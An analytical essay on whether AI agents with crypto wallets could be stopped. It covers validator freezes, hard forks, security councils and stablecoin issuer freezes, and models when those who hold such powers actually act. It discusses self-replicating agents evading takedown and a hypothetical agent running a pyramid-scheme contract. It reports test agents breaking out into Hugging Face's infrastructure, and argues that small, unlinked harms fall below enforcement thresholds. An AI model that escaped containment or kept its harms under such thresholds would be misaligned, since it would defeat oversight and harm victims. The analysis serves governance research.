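# Enforcement thresholds and AI agents that could be stopped but are not

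## The difference between being stoppable and being stopped

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a means of payment. Since 2024 developers have given some agents cryptocurrency to hold and spend. A few of these agents earn money by trading or selling services, and use it to pay for the computing they run on. The company that rents such an agent a server, the firm that issues the tokens it holds, or a court with power over its operator could often shut it down, although some writers on AI safety fear that nobody could, because no bank holds its account. Whether those who could stop an agent would do so depends on how much harm they can see, whom they can connect it to and what they would have to spend or give up to act.

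### Blockchains, keys and wallets

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions, with identical copies kept on many computers. Some of those computers, called validators, check new transactions and agree to add them. No company runs the ledger as a whole, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that a party controlling less than a majority of the network cannot halt a payment on it. But the rules depend on agreement, and validators can agree to refuse transactions from listed addresses (a validator freeze). The network can also adopt new rules that older software rejects (a hard fork), and communities have sometimes used hard forks to move funds without the holder's key.

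Money on a blockchain belongs to an address, and whoever knows the matching private key, a long secret number, can sign payments from it. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the key a bearer asset, meaning that whoever possesses it has control and nobody can revoke it as they could a password. In a self-custodied wallet, only the holder of the private key controls the account, with no bank or exchange in between. In a custodial wallet, a company such as an exchange keeps the key and can decline to sign. People say an agent "has a wallet" in both cases. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, defines an autonomous financial agent to include those with on-chain wallets, custodial accounts or delegated payment credentials, so readers can tell little from the phrase alone about who could cut the agent off.

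Anyone can see the amounts that move between blockchain addresses, but the addresses have no names attached. Attribution, which means linking an address or an action to a particular operator, person or AI system, therefore takes more work. Exchanges do much of this work because many places legally require them to identify customers who exchange tokens for ordinary money. Analysts can also infer from payment patterns that one party controls several addresses.

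A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its code. Its author usually cannot change or recall it. A stablecoin is a token, itself run by a smart contract, that its issuer keeps at the value of a currency, mostly the US dollar. Circle issues USDC and Tether issues USDT. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts, reports that both companies can block their own token at a given address (an issuer freeze) and do so in sanctions cases. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that stablecoins, above all USDC, are the main medium of exchange for agents, which need predictable prices. A company can therefore freeze the money that agents mostly use.

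Operators keep much more control over some agents than others. Wu writes that most deployments come with spending limits and a set of approved actions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) goes further, recommending human approval above a set amount, lists of permitted recipients and a way to revoke the agent's authority in an emergency. Operators keep the least control over the agents in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), which run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Each agent generates its key there, and not even the person who launched the agent can extract it.

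### The claim that nobody could stop such an agent

Marino and Juels begin by contrasting blockchains with banks. Ordinary money generally sits with a financial institution, which has to know its customers and can hold up a payment or block an account. A blockchain has no such institution, its records are permanent, and its users go by pseudonyms. Marino and Juels imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit. The agent publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the contract, and the agent may be impossible to find. Even if somebody finds the agent and switches it off, the contract may go on collecting money from new victims. They write that "accounts can never be frozen" in the version of the paper dated 10 February 2026, but that "accounts generally cannot be frozen" in another version.

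The milder wording is more accurate, for reasons Marino and Juels themselves give. They grant that custodial wallets are points of control, as are the exchanges and cash machines where people convert tokens into ordinary money. They also grant that USDC and Tether "can freeze funds selectively". They mention that programmers can write an escape hatch into a smart contract, and that a rollback has happened at least once on Ethereum, where a hard fork in 2016 undid the theft from The DAO, an investment fund built on smart contracts.

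They answer that the controls have gaps. Some exchanges barely check identities, and criminals launder money through stablecoins despite the freeze function. That is fair, but it is a different claim from saying that nobody can freeze the accounts. The laundering is evidence about how often and how soon issuers use their power to block tokens, not about whether they have it.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, overstate the matter in a similar way. Writing about the prospect of agents that support themselves financially and copy themselves from host to host, they say that cryptographic wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". This is true of the key but misleading about the money, because an issuer can freeze the stablecoins in a wallet without disabling the wallet itself. They also concede that shutting down the machine an agent runs on can disable it "irrespective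 of its balance". An agent would escape that dependence only if its copies appeared faster than others took them down, and Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists so far. In their view, central control "affects prevalence, not existence". They do not point out that the takedown rate depends on what hosts actually do rather than what they could do, so if hosts take nothing down, even an agent that never copies itself survives.

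Juels also co-edited the survey by Allen and colleagues, which makes this distinction more carefully. Allen and colleagues reserve the term Unstoppable Autonomous Agent for agents that "cannot be shut down", and treat a wallet as optional. In a chapter on misconceptions, they separate intelligence autonomy, an agent's capacity to act on its own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, its resistance to tampering and shutdown. A wallet gives an agent automation but adds to neither kind of autonomy. The agent can pay without asking a person each time, but an administrator can still turn off the server.

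Allen and colleagues leave open which technical and institutional mechanisms could "reliably detect and shut down" such agents on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. That question makes sense only if "unstoppable" means unstoppable by present means, since no mechanism could shut down an agent that can never be stopped. The definition also leaves out agents that a host or an issuer could stop now but does not, even though these are no better than unstoppable agents for the people they harm.

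### From having a power to using it

An agent that could be stopped is stopped only if at least one layer acts. A layer is any body or group able to interrupt the agent: a chain's validators, a token issuer, an exchange, a state, an AI company or a hosting firm. Readers who accept the corrections above can easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that an agent will not last because one or more layers have the means to stop it.

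*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example that doesn't involve AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. There was a marked stop button beside them, which any of them could have pressed without anyone's permission. The man died ten days later.

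Perez then looks for stops and missing stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He had two language models from rival laboratories code 1,400 incidents independently, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent because there was no legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126) for it. Perez classed none of the 1,213 as impossible to stop even in principle.

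These figures make it hard to assume that people use the powers they have, but they do not apply directly to agents with wallets. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents, and Perez says it is hard to distinguish an unused stop from an absent one. Only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, and most of those caused physical harm. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent for an agentic system, the missing piece was technology. Agentic systems were also stopped more often than non-agentic ones (32% against 18%). The database includes only reported harms, so its coverage is weakest for small losses that attract little notice, which are also the most likely to go unanswered.

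A layer can sometimes stop an agent without identifying it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment and into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face was defending its own machines, but a layer needs attribution to act against the agent itself, its operator, or money at another address.

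### When a layer acts

The intervention threshold is the combination of size, visibility and attribution below which a layer does not act in practice, whether or not any rule states it. Activity that a layer has both the power and the grounds to stop, but leaves alone, is sub-threshold activity. A simple rule captures most of what matters. A layer acts when

p × L > C

where L is the loss that acting would avert, p is the chance that acting works, and C is the cost. The cost includes staff time, legal risk and harm to bystanders. It also includes the precedent, because a layer that steps in once will hear from everyone who wants it to step in again. Dividing both sides by p turns the threshold into a sum of money: L has to exceed C/p.

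Suppose that acting costs $50,000 and has a one-in-four chance of working. The threshold is then $50,000 / 0.25, or $200,000. Now suppose that an agent causes 1,000 losses of $300 each, all of which a successful intervention would prevent or recover. The total is $300,000, which is above the threshold. But a layer that receives 1,000 unconnected complaints compares an expected benefit of $75 with a cost of $50,000 for each one, so it never acts. If someone links the complaints, the expected benefit becomes $75,000 and acting is worthwhile. Linking 667 of them would be enough.

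Linking complaints also costs money. Acting on the whole series yields $25,000 more than it costs, but a single $300 complaint doesn't show whether a series exists. If the estimated chance is one in ten, a layer should spend no more than $2,500 on finding out. Cheaper tracing can therefore bring more cases over the threshold even when C and p stay the same.

In this rule, L is the loss as the layer values it, and a private company may put little weight on strangers' losses unless publicity or the law makes it bear them. If a legal duty adds a cost F for failing to act, the layer acts when p × L + F > C, and a large enough F will make it act even when the loss is trivial. The rule also treats each layer as if it decided alone. The riders at the escalator could have saved a life with almost no effort, and this kind of calculation doesn't explain what they did. Each may have left it to someone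 else. An exchange, an issuer and a host that all know about the same agent could do the same, in which case the rule overstates how ready they are to act.

### Four reasons for inaction

Sometimes a layer leaves an agent alone because nobody noticed anything. Marino and Juels worry that a rogue agent's routine trading might not stand out from other trading on a blockchain. The layer then treats L as zero, whatever the real loss.

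In other cases people see the harm but cannot attribute it. Existing rules can assign responsibility when a company deploys an agent, but Wu describes the position of agents deployed by anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure as unresolved. Failed attribution lowers p, because blocking one address achieves little if the operator's other addresses remain unknown. It also keeps L low, because small losses are never added together. Allen and colleagues raise a legal form of the same problem. Financial regulation depends on identifying an operator, and if no human directs an agent's transactions, it is unclear whom enforcement would reach, even after investigators have traced every payment.

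The organization responsible for a layer may also know what is happening and who is behind it, and decide that acting is not worthwhile. This is the clearest case of a threshold, but it is hard to observe from outside because an organization that declines to act seldom has to say so.

Finally, an agent may be left running because it has done nothing unlawful, in which case no enforcement threshold is involved. If an agent trades lawfully with its own money, prosecutors have no offence to charge, and the authorities may leave it alone however large it grows. Private companies have somewhat wider grounds to act, since their terms of service can forbid what the law allows. Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with a crypto wallet, publicly promoted a joke token called GOAT until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Marino and Juels list it among the uses of such agents, not among the harms.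 An agent's survival is evidence of a threshold only if someone who could stop it had grounds to do so, so the fact that nobody shut down Terminal of Truths doesn't show how much wrongdoing enforcers overlook.

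## Hard forks, validator freezes and security councils

Validators can stop money on a blockchain even when no company holds it, and they need only an address, not the owner's name. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 601 hacks from 2016 to 2026 in which an emergency power could in theory have limited the damage. Somebody used such a power in 130 of them, which account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost, an average of about $58 million each. The other 471 average about $4 million.

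The gap suggests that size matters, but it doesn't establish a cut-off. Fewer than 50 hacks make up about 80% of the losses, so a few very large thefts pull the averages up. The count also includes stablecoin issuers and the teams behind individual applications, which can usually act more easily than a whole chain can. And some of the 471 systems may have had no built-in emergency power, in which case nobody decided against using one.

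### How a chain freezes or moves money

A validator freeze works only if enough validators take part. One validator can leave a payment out of the blocks (batches of transactions) it produces, but on most chains the next validator can still include it. So those who agree to the freeze must also reject any block that contains a forbidden payment. On Ethereum in 2016, this took a majority. On Sui, a newer chain, validators holding two-thirds of the stake (the tokens pledged as a deposit) must sign each transaction, so validators holding slightly more than a third can block one by refusing to sign.

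Developers call such a freeze a soft fork, because blocks that follow the stricter rule still satisfy the old ones. Szilágyi (2016) explained in *DAO Wars* how Ethereum would decide on one. Miners, who then did the work that validators do now, could vote through the gas limit, a cap on the computation in each block. Those in favour of the freeze would lower the limit, and those against would keep it at 4.7 million. If the limit was 4 million or below about six days later, every miner with the new software would start blocking the payments, including those who had voted against. Miners who hadn't installed the software would count as votes against. If the freeze passed, they would either lose the blocks they mined or end up on a separate chain.

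A freeze leaves the money where it is. To give it back, the network has to move it without the key holder's signature, which normally takes a hard fork. Developers write an exception into the software, operators install the new version before a set block, and at that block the software moves the funds. On 15 July 2016, five or six days before Ethereum's hard fork was due, Wilcke published the plan for it in *To fork or not to fork* (2016). Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. A poll of ether holders would decide only whether Geth, the main client software, supported the fork by default.

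Operators who refuse a hard fork can keep running the old rules, and if enough of them do, the chain splits. On chains where validators pledge a deposit, refusing can also cost them money. Before the December 2025 fork, Gnosis Chain's head of infrastructure warned that nodes that failed to follow the majority of stake would incur penalties.

Some chains give emergency powers to a committee instead. Arbitrum processes transactions itself but relies on contracts on Ethereum, and its Security Council can change those contracts at once if nine of its twelve members sign. The council used this power in April 2026 against the thief who had robbed KelpDAO, a crypto investment service. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council took these steps in a single transaction:

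1. It added a function to the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that a message could appear to come from any chosen address.
2. It sent a message in the thief's name, moving 30,766 ether to an address that the thief does not control.
3. It restored the original contract.

Validators had nothing to install, and token holders vote only on what happens to the money next.

Elem and Talmon compared response times in 52 interventions whose details they could verify. The median was about 30 minutes where a fixed group of keyholders could act. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, while votes and network-wide agreement took days or weeks. These times run from the first credible alert rather than from the theft. After thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed.

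### The DAO and two losses that Ethereum did not reverse

In June 2016 an attacker drained 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million, from The DAO. The attacker used the fund's own procedure for splitting off a new fund. The code blocked withdrawals from any new fund for several weeks, so the money stayed in a known place while people argued about it.

Developers first proposed the freeze that Szilágyi described. It would have blocked every offshoot of The DAO, including those that investors had created legitimately, until a later update let them through. They abandoned it within days, after researchers found that an attacker could exploit it to overload the network. Miners would have had to process transactions before rejecting them, and would have earned no fee.

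The hard fork was the only option left, and the waiting period allowed little time for it. Wilcke wrote that a change would become impractical unless people adopted it quickly. The fork moved the ether from a list of accounts into a refund contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether, without reversing other people's transactions. Most miners upgraded about a month after the theft, but some kept the old rules, and their chain still exists as Ethereum Classic.

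Ethereum has not used a hard fork to recover anyone's funds since The DAO. In November 2017 a user destroyed a piece of shared code that many wallets made by Parity, a software company, depended on. Nobody could move the ether in those wallets afterwards, though none had been stolen. EIP-999, a 2018 proposal, would have restored the code with a hard fork. The locked ether was worth more in dollars than The DAO's loss, the addresses were public, and the owners were not in dispute. But a poll weighted by ether holdings went against the proposal, and Ethereum never adopted it. Opponents objected to making a second exception, particularly one that would help a company close to Ethereum's founders.

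The February 2025 theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, was far larger. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* notes that the thieves took $1.5 billion and that the FBI blamed a North Korean group. Some people called for Ethereum to reverse the theft, but the thieves were already moving the ether. Once stolen ether has passed through exchanges and trades, taking it back means taking it from people who may have bought it honestly. Undoing the trades would also undo whatever those people did next.

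In dollars, the Bybit theft was 30 times the size of The DAO theft. But The DAO theft took more than 4% of all the ether in existence, while the Parity and Bybit losses came to less than 1% each.

### Interventions on other chains

In October 2022, a $570 million hack exploited a bridge on BNB Chain, a network that grew out of the exchange Binance. Elem and Talmon recount that validators agreed to stop producing blocks. This limited the loss but also suspended everyone else's transactions. BNB Chain also wrote a blacklist of addresses into its software.

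On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators refused transactions from two of the thief's addresses, which left $162 million stuck there. About $61 million had already gone to Ethereum, according to CryptoRank. Cetus then asked for a vote on returning the frozen money. Under the Sui Foundation's rules, more than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, yes had to outweigh no, and the foundation's own stake did not count. The vote could last seven days but closed after two, with 90.9% of stake in favour. The approved upgrade let a specified address act as each of the thief's addresses for only one transaction, written in advance. The money went to a wallet that required four of six signatures, with the keys shared among Cetus, the foundation and an outside auditor.

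Arbitrum's council recovered about $71 million of the $292 million stolen from KelpDAO on 18 April 2026. It acted about two days after the theft, at 11:26pm Eastern time on 20 April, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, which cites Arbitrum's announcement on X. Arbitrum's forum post gives the same time on 21 April, but that date must be wrong, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26am on 21 April. Arbitrum said that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity.

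Validators on Gnosis Chain acted over a much smaller sum, about $9.4 million. It was part of the $116 million to $150 million, depending on the report, that a thief took in November 2025 from Balancer, an exchange that operates on several chains. The validators froze the money with an emergency soft fork. On 12 December Philippe Schommers, the head of infrastructure at Gnosis, asked them to install a hard fork that would return it, and the hard fork took effect ten days later. Some reports describe the fork as governance-approved, but Gnosis states that GnosisDAO, through which token holders vote, does not control the chain directly, so the decision lay with the validators who installed the software.

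In December 2019, VeChain's validators blocked a thief's addresses after $6.6 million in tokens was stolen from the VeChain Foundation, the organization behind the chain. The community later approved destroying 727 million tokens. Flow's validators halted their network over a smaller loss in December 2025, after an attacker created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. That amount understates what the validators were protecting, because counterfeiting threatens everyone who holds the token. Elem and Talmon report that Flow's recovery restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total.

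The table lists the main cases in order of size, including two hacks on Gnosis Chain in 2022 that did not lead to a recovery.

| Case | Amount, with share of the chain where known | Time to action | Attribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, on Ethereum (2025) | $1.5 billion; under 1% of all ether | No action | FBI blamed a North Korean group | Not reversed |
| BNB Chain (2022) | $570 million | Hours | Addresses only | Chain halted, addresses blacklisted |
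| Sui (2025) | $162 million frozen of about $223 million | Hours to freeze; two-day vote, which ended a week after the theft | Addresses only | Frozen money returned |
| Parity, on Ethereum (2017) | More than The DAO in dollars; under 1% of all ether | No action | No theft; owners known | Still locked |
| Arbitrum (2026) | $71 million of $292 million | About two days | Police information on the thief's identity | Moved out of the thief's control |
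| The DAO, on Ethereum (2016) | $50 million; over 4% of all ether | About a month | Addresses only | Refunded |
| Agave and Hundred Finance, on Gnosis Chain (2022) | About $10 million, by a user's estimate | No recovery | Not a factor in the fork proposal | Fork proposed only to repair code |
| Balancer, on Gnosis Chain (2025) | $9.4 million; about 7% of deposits | Freeze in November; hard fork seven weeks after the theft | Addresses only | Recovered |
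| VeChain (2019) | $6.6 million | Same month | Addresses only | Blocked, tokens destroyed |

### Why some losses led to action

The size of the losses can't be the whole explanation. In March 2022 hackers emptied two lending services on Gnosis Chain, Agave and Hundred Finance. A commenter on *GIP-31*, the resulting proposal for a hard fork, put users' losses at about $10 million, slightly more than the chain recovered in 2025. Yet the proposal would have replaced only the flawed token code, and the commenter hoped that a later one would repay the victims.

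Whether the money is still within reach matters more. The Cetus theft comes close to a controlled experiment, because the thief, the victims and the validators were the same throughout. The validators returned the $162 million that was still on Sui but could do nothing about the $61 million that had left. Arbitrum's council likewise recovered only what was on Arbitrum, and the thieves kept moving money elsewhere after the freeze. The DAO's money stayed in place because of a rule in the fund's own code.

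The Parity case shows that a reachable balance isn't enough to bring about a fork. Parity users' ether was stuck in known addresses, but no thief was about to withdraw it. Ethereum therefore had no deadline, and people who opposed a fork only had to wait. The DAO's investors had a reachable balance and a deadline of a few weeks to save it.

A small group of validators can coordinate faster. BNB Chain had a few dozen and Sui roughly a hundred, and both froze money within hours. Gnosis Chain is harder to explain this way, because The Defiant's *Gnosis Chain to Abandon Its Validator Set and Settle to Ethereum* reports that it had more than 100,000 validators in 2022 and still had about 52,000 in July 2026. Fewer people than that had to agree, though, since each validator requires a deposit of only one GNO, the chain's token, and one operator can run many validators. Having few decision-makers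 probably affects how quickly a chain acts more than whether it acts.

Public outcry is the hardest factor to test. Elem and Talmon scored 271 posts about interventions from −1 (hostile) to +1 (supportive), and the average was +0.028, close to neutral. Only three of the posts concerned the Gnosis case. The scores also measure attitudes to interventions, so they can't show whether anger at a theft caused one. The identity of the victims is a better clue. VeChain's validators were protecting the chain's own foundation, and The DAO's investors included many of Ethereum's users and developers. Victims like these raise L in the p × L > C rule.

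Knowing the thief's identity made little difference to whether anyone intervened. Most of the interventions targeted an address whose controller was unknown, and no one intervened on Ethereum after the Bybit theft even though the FBI had named a culprit. Validators could therefore freeze an AI agent's address without first working out whether a person or a program controlled it. But nearly all the cases above began with a single event that drained millions of dollars and that the victims noticed. None of them involved validators pursuing a long series of small losses, and there are too few cases, most of them famous, to show how large a loss must be before validators act.

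### How many chains have a freeze function

Bybit (2025) published the only large count of chains that can freeze funds. Its Lazarus Security Lab examined 166 chains and found freeze functions in 16. Another 19 could add one with fairly minor changes. The lab used an AI-assisted tool to search each chain's code for blacklists, transaction filters and settings that operators can change while the chain is running, and people then checked the results.

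Protos reports that five chains, including BNB Chain and VeChain, had a blacklist written into their software. Ten others, including Sui and EOS, kept theirs in settings files on validators' own machines, and one, Huobi Eco Chain, used a smart contract.

As an exchange, Bybit is not a neutral party. It had lost $1.5 billion to theft nine months earlier, and theft victims gain when chains can freeze money. It also competes for customers with services that promise no central control. DailyCoin's *16 Major Blockchains Can Freeze User Funds* reports that the Sui freeze prompted the study. The count could still be right, though VeChain disputes its own inclusion. It denies having a built-in freeze but says its software lets validators reject transactions once the community has approved this. The two sides seem to agree on what the code can do but disagree about whether a power that needs a vote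 counts as a freeze function.

A search of existing code also misses chains that could add a freeze when they need one. Neither Ethereum nor Gnosis Chain is among the 16 or the 19, although Ethereum moved The DAO's money in 2016 and Gnosis froze $9.4 million in the same month that Bybit published its count. Arbitrum was among the 19, and five months later its council added the function it needed and removed it in the same transaction. Armin Reiter, an analyst whom Protos cites, argues that any chain can implement a freeze and that what matters is whether its validators would accept it.

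Having a freeze function does not guarantee that it works. After the Balancer theft, Sonic, another chain, froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds still escaped the freeze because it did not cover every kind of transfer.

### Small claims on EOS and many wallets on Juno

EOS launched in June 2018 with 21 block producers, which acted as validators, and an arbitration forum where ordinary users could bring disputes. Thieves had stolen some users' keys before the launch. Within days of the launch, the producers froze a handful of accounts on these users' behalf, before the forum had ruled. The forum later approved the freeze and ordered a longer list of accounts frozen, promising to give its reasons afterwards.

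Both steps drew criticism, the first because the producers had acted without a ruling and the second because the arbitrators had not explained theirs. Freezing an account also worked only if all 21 producers kept the same list of blocked accounts up to date, since they took turns making blocks. In 2019 a newly elected producer failed to update its list, and a blocked account moved its tokens. EOS replaced its constitution that year and dropped the arbitration forum.

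EOS shows that a chain can act for individual victims if it has few validators and somebody to judge the claims. But every claim, whatever the sum, needed evidence, a decision and an update by every producer. That work achieves far more when it is done once for a $162 million theft than when it has to be repeated for each stolen account.

In 2022, Juno's token holders voted to take most of one holder's tokens, which he had received in a giveaway rather than stolen. Juno had given free tokens to people who held another chain's token, with a limit for each address. He had many addresses, so he received far more than the limit was meant to allow. Before the vote, other holders linked his addresses through the public ledger and worried about his voting power. He replied that he was investing for other people and had not set out to cheat. Because of a copying error, the upgrade that carried out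 the decision first sent the tokens to an address that nobody controlled, and the developers had to correct it.

Splitting the tokens had kept each address within the limit, but it offered no protection once people added up the balances. The total was large enough to concern everyone else who voted. The case does not show that token holders would make the same effort if many small balances had a small total.

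### Whether every hack should lead to a fork

When Gnosis announced its hard fork, supporters argued that refusing to help was also a choice. The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability* quotes Lefteris Karapetsas, founder of a portfolio-tracking service, as writing that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". The validators could return the money, and the victims would lose it if they didn't. Schommers added that the fork would leave the chain's history unchanged. He thought validators should eventually lose the power to censor transactions, but that they could use it openly to protect users until then.

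Opponents worried more about how future thefts would be handled than about this one. Batycka's *Gnosis Chain activates hard fork to recover $9.4M frozen during Balancer exploit* quotes a forum user who wanted a process that would cover all similar cases, "not just those that benefit one party or another". Another user asked what would stop the community from overriding the chain more often. Coinspeaker quotes the commentator Ignas asking, "Do we hard fork for every hack?" Ignas also thought the damage was already done, since the November freeze had shown that validators could block an address. DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* reports complaints of "unequal treatment", because earlier victims on the chain had not received a fork.

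The opponents have the stronger point about fairness, because without a rule, help depends on who the victims are and how much attention they attract. But a rule that promised a fork after every hack would be unworkable. *Who can govern Gnosis Chain*, a forum post written after the 2022 hacks, lists 14 groups that would all have to accept a hard fork to avoid a split, including wallets, exchanges and the teams that write the software. During the 2022 debate, the founder of one project on the chain complained that six days was too short to check whether the proposed fork would lock up the project's tokens. The 2025 fork took weeks of work and delayed an upgrade that would have kept Gnosis Chain compatible with Ethereum.

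A precedent also has a cost that doesn't appear on any schedule. Elem and Talmon argue that an emergency power makes a chain less attractive even when nobody uses it, and they estimate this standing cost as

market value × discount × (1 − s)

where the discount is the fraction of value lost because the power exists, and s is the community's attitude on the scale from −1 to +1. For a chain worth $300 million, a discount of 3% and a neutral community (s = 0), the cost is $9 million. That is about as much as the Gnosis fork recovered. GNO did in fact fall by 3% to about $115 as the debate began, when all the tokens in circulation were worth roughly $300 million. But the whole crypto market was falling too, so the drop can't be put down to the fork. Elem and Talmon themselves warn that nobody can estimate these costs with much confidence.

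Several people proposed publishing criteria in advance as a compromise. Gnosis's vice-president of technology planned to draft a framework in January 2026. That month Friederike Ernst, a co-founder of Gnosis, listed factors that the team might consider, including the type of exploit, whether the code had passed an audit and the share of the chain's deposits affected. Elem, who took part in the consultation, recommended a fixed threshold for each factor. Arbitrum users asked their council for something similar after April 2026, pointing out that it had no published criteria for using its power.

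Published thresholds would make decisions more consistent, but they would also determine in advance which victims get no help. If Gnosis Chain had required a loss of 5% of deposits before intervening, the minimum in December 2025 would have been about $6.9 million. The Balancer loss would have qualified, but a series of thefts from individual users would not, unless someone connected them and the rule allowed their losses to be added together.

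In 2026 GnosisDAO voted to retire Gnosis Chain's validators and rely on Ethereum for security. At first, Gnosis Ltd will run the only service that puts transactions in order. It will not be able to forge balances or reverse settled transactions, but it could delay or exclude new ones. Refusing payments from an address would then require a decision by one company instead of agreement among thousands of validators.

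## Stablecoin freezes and reports from exchanges

Gnosis Chain's validators took seven weeks to return $9.4 million, but a stablecoin issuer can block its own token at any address without consulting anyone else. The work is the same whether the address holds $15 or $15 million. Because blocking takes so little work, the threshold for enforcement depends mainly on the earlier steps, in which somebody has to notice the address, connect it to wrongdoing and give the issuer a reason to act.

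### From a request to a blocked address

Tether usually freezes USDT at the request of a police officer. According to BlockSec's *1.26 billion frozen USDT blacklisting on Ethereum and Tron in 2025*, an analysis by a blockchain security company, an investigator writes to Tether from an official email domain, names the suspect addresses and cites legal grounds. Tether does not require a court order, and in urgent cases it has acted on an informal email and received the paperwork later. It works with more than 275 agencies in 59 jurisdictions and processed more than 900 of their requests over three years.

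Tether freezes some addresses without waiting for a request. Since December 2023 it has blocked every address on the sanctions list of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, starting with the 161 already listed. It also acts on leads from a joint unit with the tracing company TRM Labs and Tron, the blockchain that carries most USDT payments. Tether was more cautious in 2022, when it said it would freeze a private wallet at the request of a verified officer but declined to block addresses linked to Tornado Cash, a sanctioned service that obscures where coins came from, until law enforcement told it to. Its terms now permit any freeze that the law requires or that Tether judges prudent, according to BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026).

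After Tether approves a freeze, the rest happens in the token's own smart contract:

1. Tether sends the contract an instruction called addBlackList, with the address to block. The contract obeys only one owner account, which several Tether officials control jointly.
2. The contract adds the address to its list and from then on rejects any attempt to send USDT from it. The holder gets no warning.
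3. If a court later orders a seizure, Tether can delete the balance with a second instruction and issue the same amount to the police or the victim.

On Tron, up to 44 minutes can pass between the first official's approval and the second's. BlockSec cites a finding that more than $78 million left targeted addresses during such gaps. The seizure in the third step requires much more evidence than the freeze. The applicant in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant*, which concerned five Tether addresses, had to swear to the grounds under penalty of perjury before a federal court in Illinois.

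A frozen address can still receive USDT but cannot send it. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), a study by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that people had paid $918 million into addresses after Tether froze them. These payment records contradict BlockSec, which writes that a frozen address cannot receive USDT either.

Circle usually waits for a court order before it blocks an address. Its written policy allows a block only when a law, a court or another authority with jurisdiction over the company requires it, or when Circle itself decides that not blocking would threaten the security of its token, USDC, for example after a theft of the keys that create new USDC. A blocked address cannot send or receive USDC. Circle cannot block only the stolen tokens at an address, so it reserves the right to object when an order covers an address where a platform pools many customers' money.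 It reverses a block only after formal confirmation that the order no longer applies or the security threat has passed. CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* points out that the general terms for USDC give Circle more discretion than this policy suggests.

Neither company's stated policy sets a minimum amount.

### What the frozen balances show

Bitquery counted every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron from the first one, in November 2017, to 12 August 2026. Tether froze 11,045 addresses, which held $5.85 billion at the time they were frozen. Among addresses that were not already empty, the median balance was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron. The averages were about ten times as high or more, because 1% of the addresses held over 40% of the money. About one funded address in six held less than $1,000.

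BlockSec's figures for 2025 show the lower end in more detail. They cover 4,163 addresses, of which the table accounts for all but 50.

| Balance when Tether froze the address | Addresses | Total frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,404 | $0 |
| Up to $100 | 308 | $4,588 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 129 | $56,115 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 330 | $1.57 million |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 813 | $35.66 million |
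| $100,000 to $1 million | 854 | $273.87 million |
| $1 million to $10 million | 257 | $631.74 million |
| Over $10 million | 18 | $313.15 million |

More than half of these addresses held less than $10,000 when Tether froze them, and 308 of them held $15 on average. A small balance doesn't necessarily mean that Tether acted over a trivial sum, since much more money may have passed through the address before the freeze. BlockSec interprets the empty addresses as ones that had already moved illicit money on, and that Tether blocked to prevent anyone from using them again.

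Once investigators have a case, adding another address to the list takes almost no extra work. Someone who traces a $2 million fraud through 40 addresses can name all 40, including one with $15 left in it. The number of addresses per request fits this explanation. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by the crypto payment screening company AMLBot, counts 7,268 USDT addresses frozen in those three years. That is about eight for each of the roughly 900 police requests, although some freezes were made without a request.

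Neither the smallest freeze nor the median measures the smallest harm that makes Tether act. Measuring that would take a list of requests sorted by the size of the loss, including those Tether turned down. Bitquery notes that Tether does not publish why it freezes particular addresses. The figures do rule out a minimum balance below which Tether leaves an address alone.

Stablecoin issuers freeze addresses on the US sanctions list regardless of the amount involved. Bitquery found all 180 listed addresses frozen, 80 on Ethereum and 100 on Tron. The legal penalty for failing to freeze one, F in the rule p × L + F > C, is large enough to outweigh everything else, and OFAC has already found the address.

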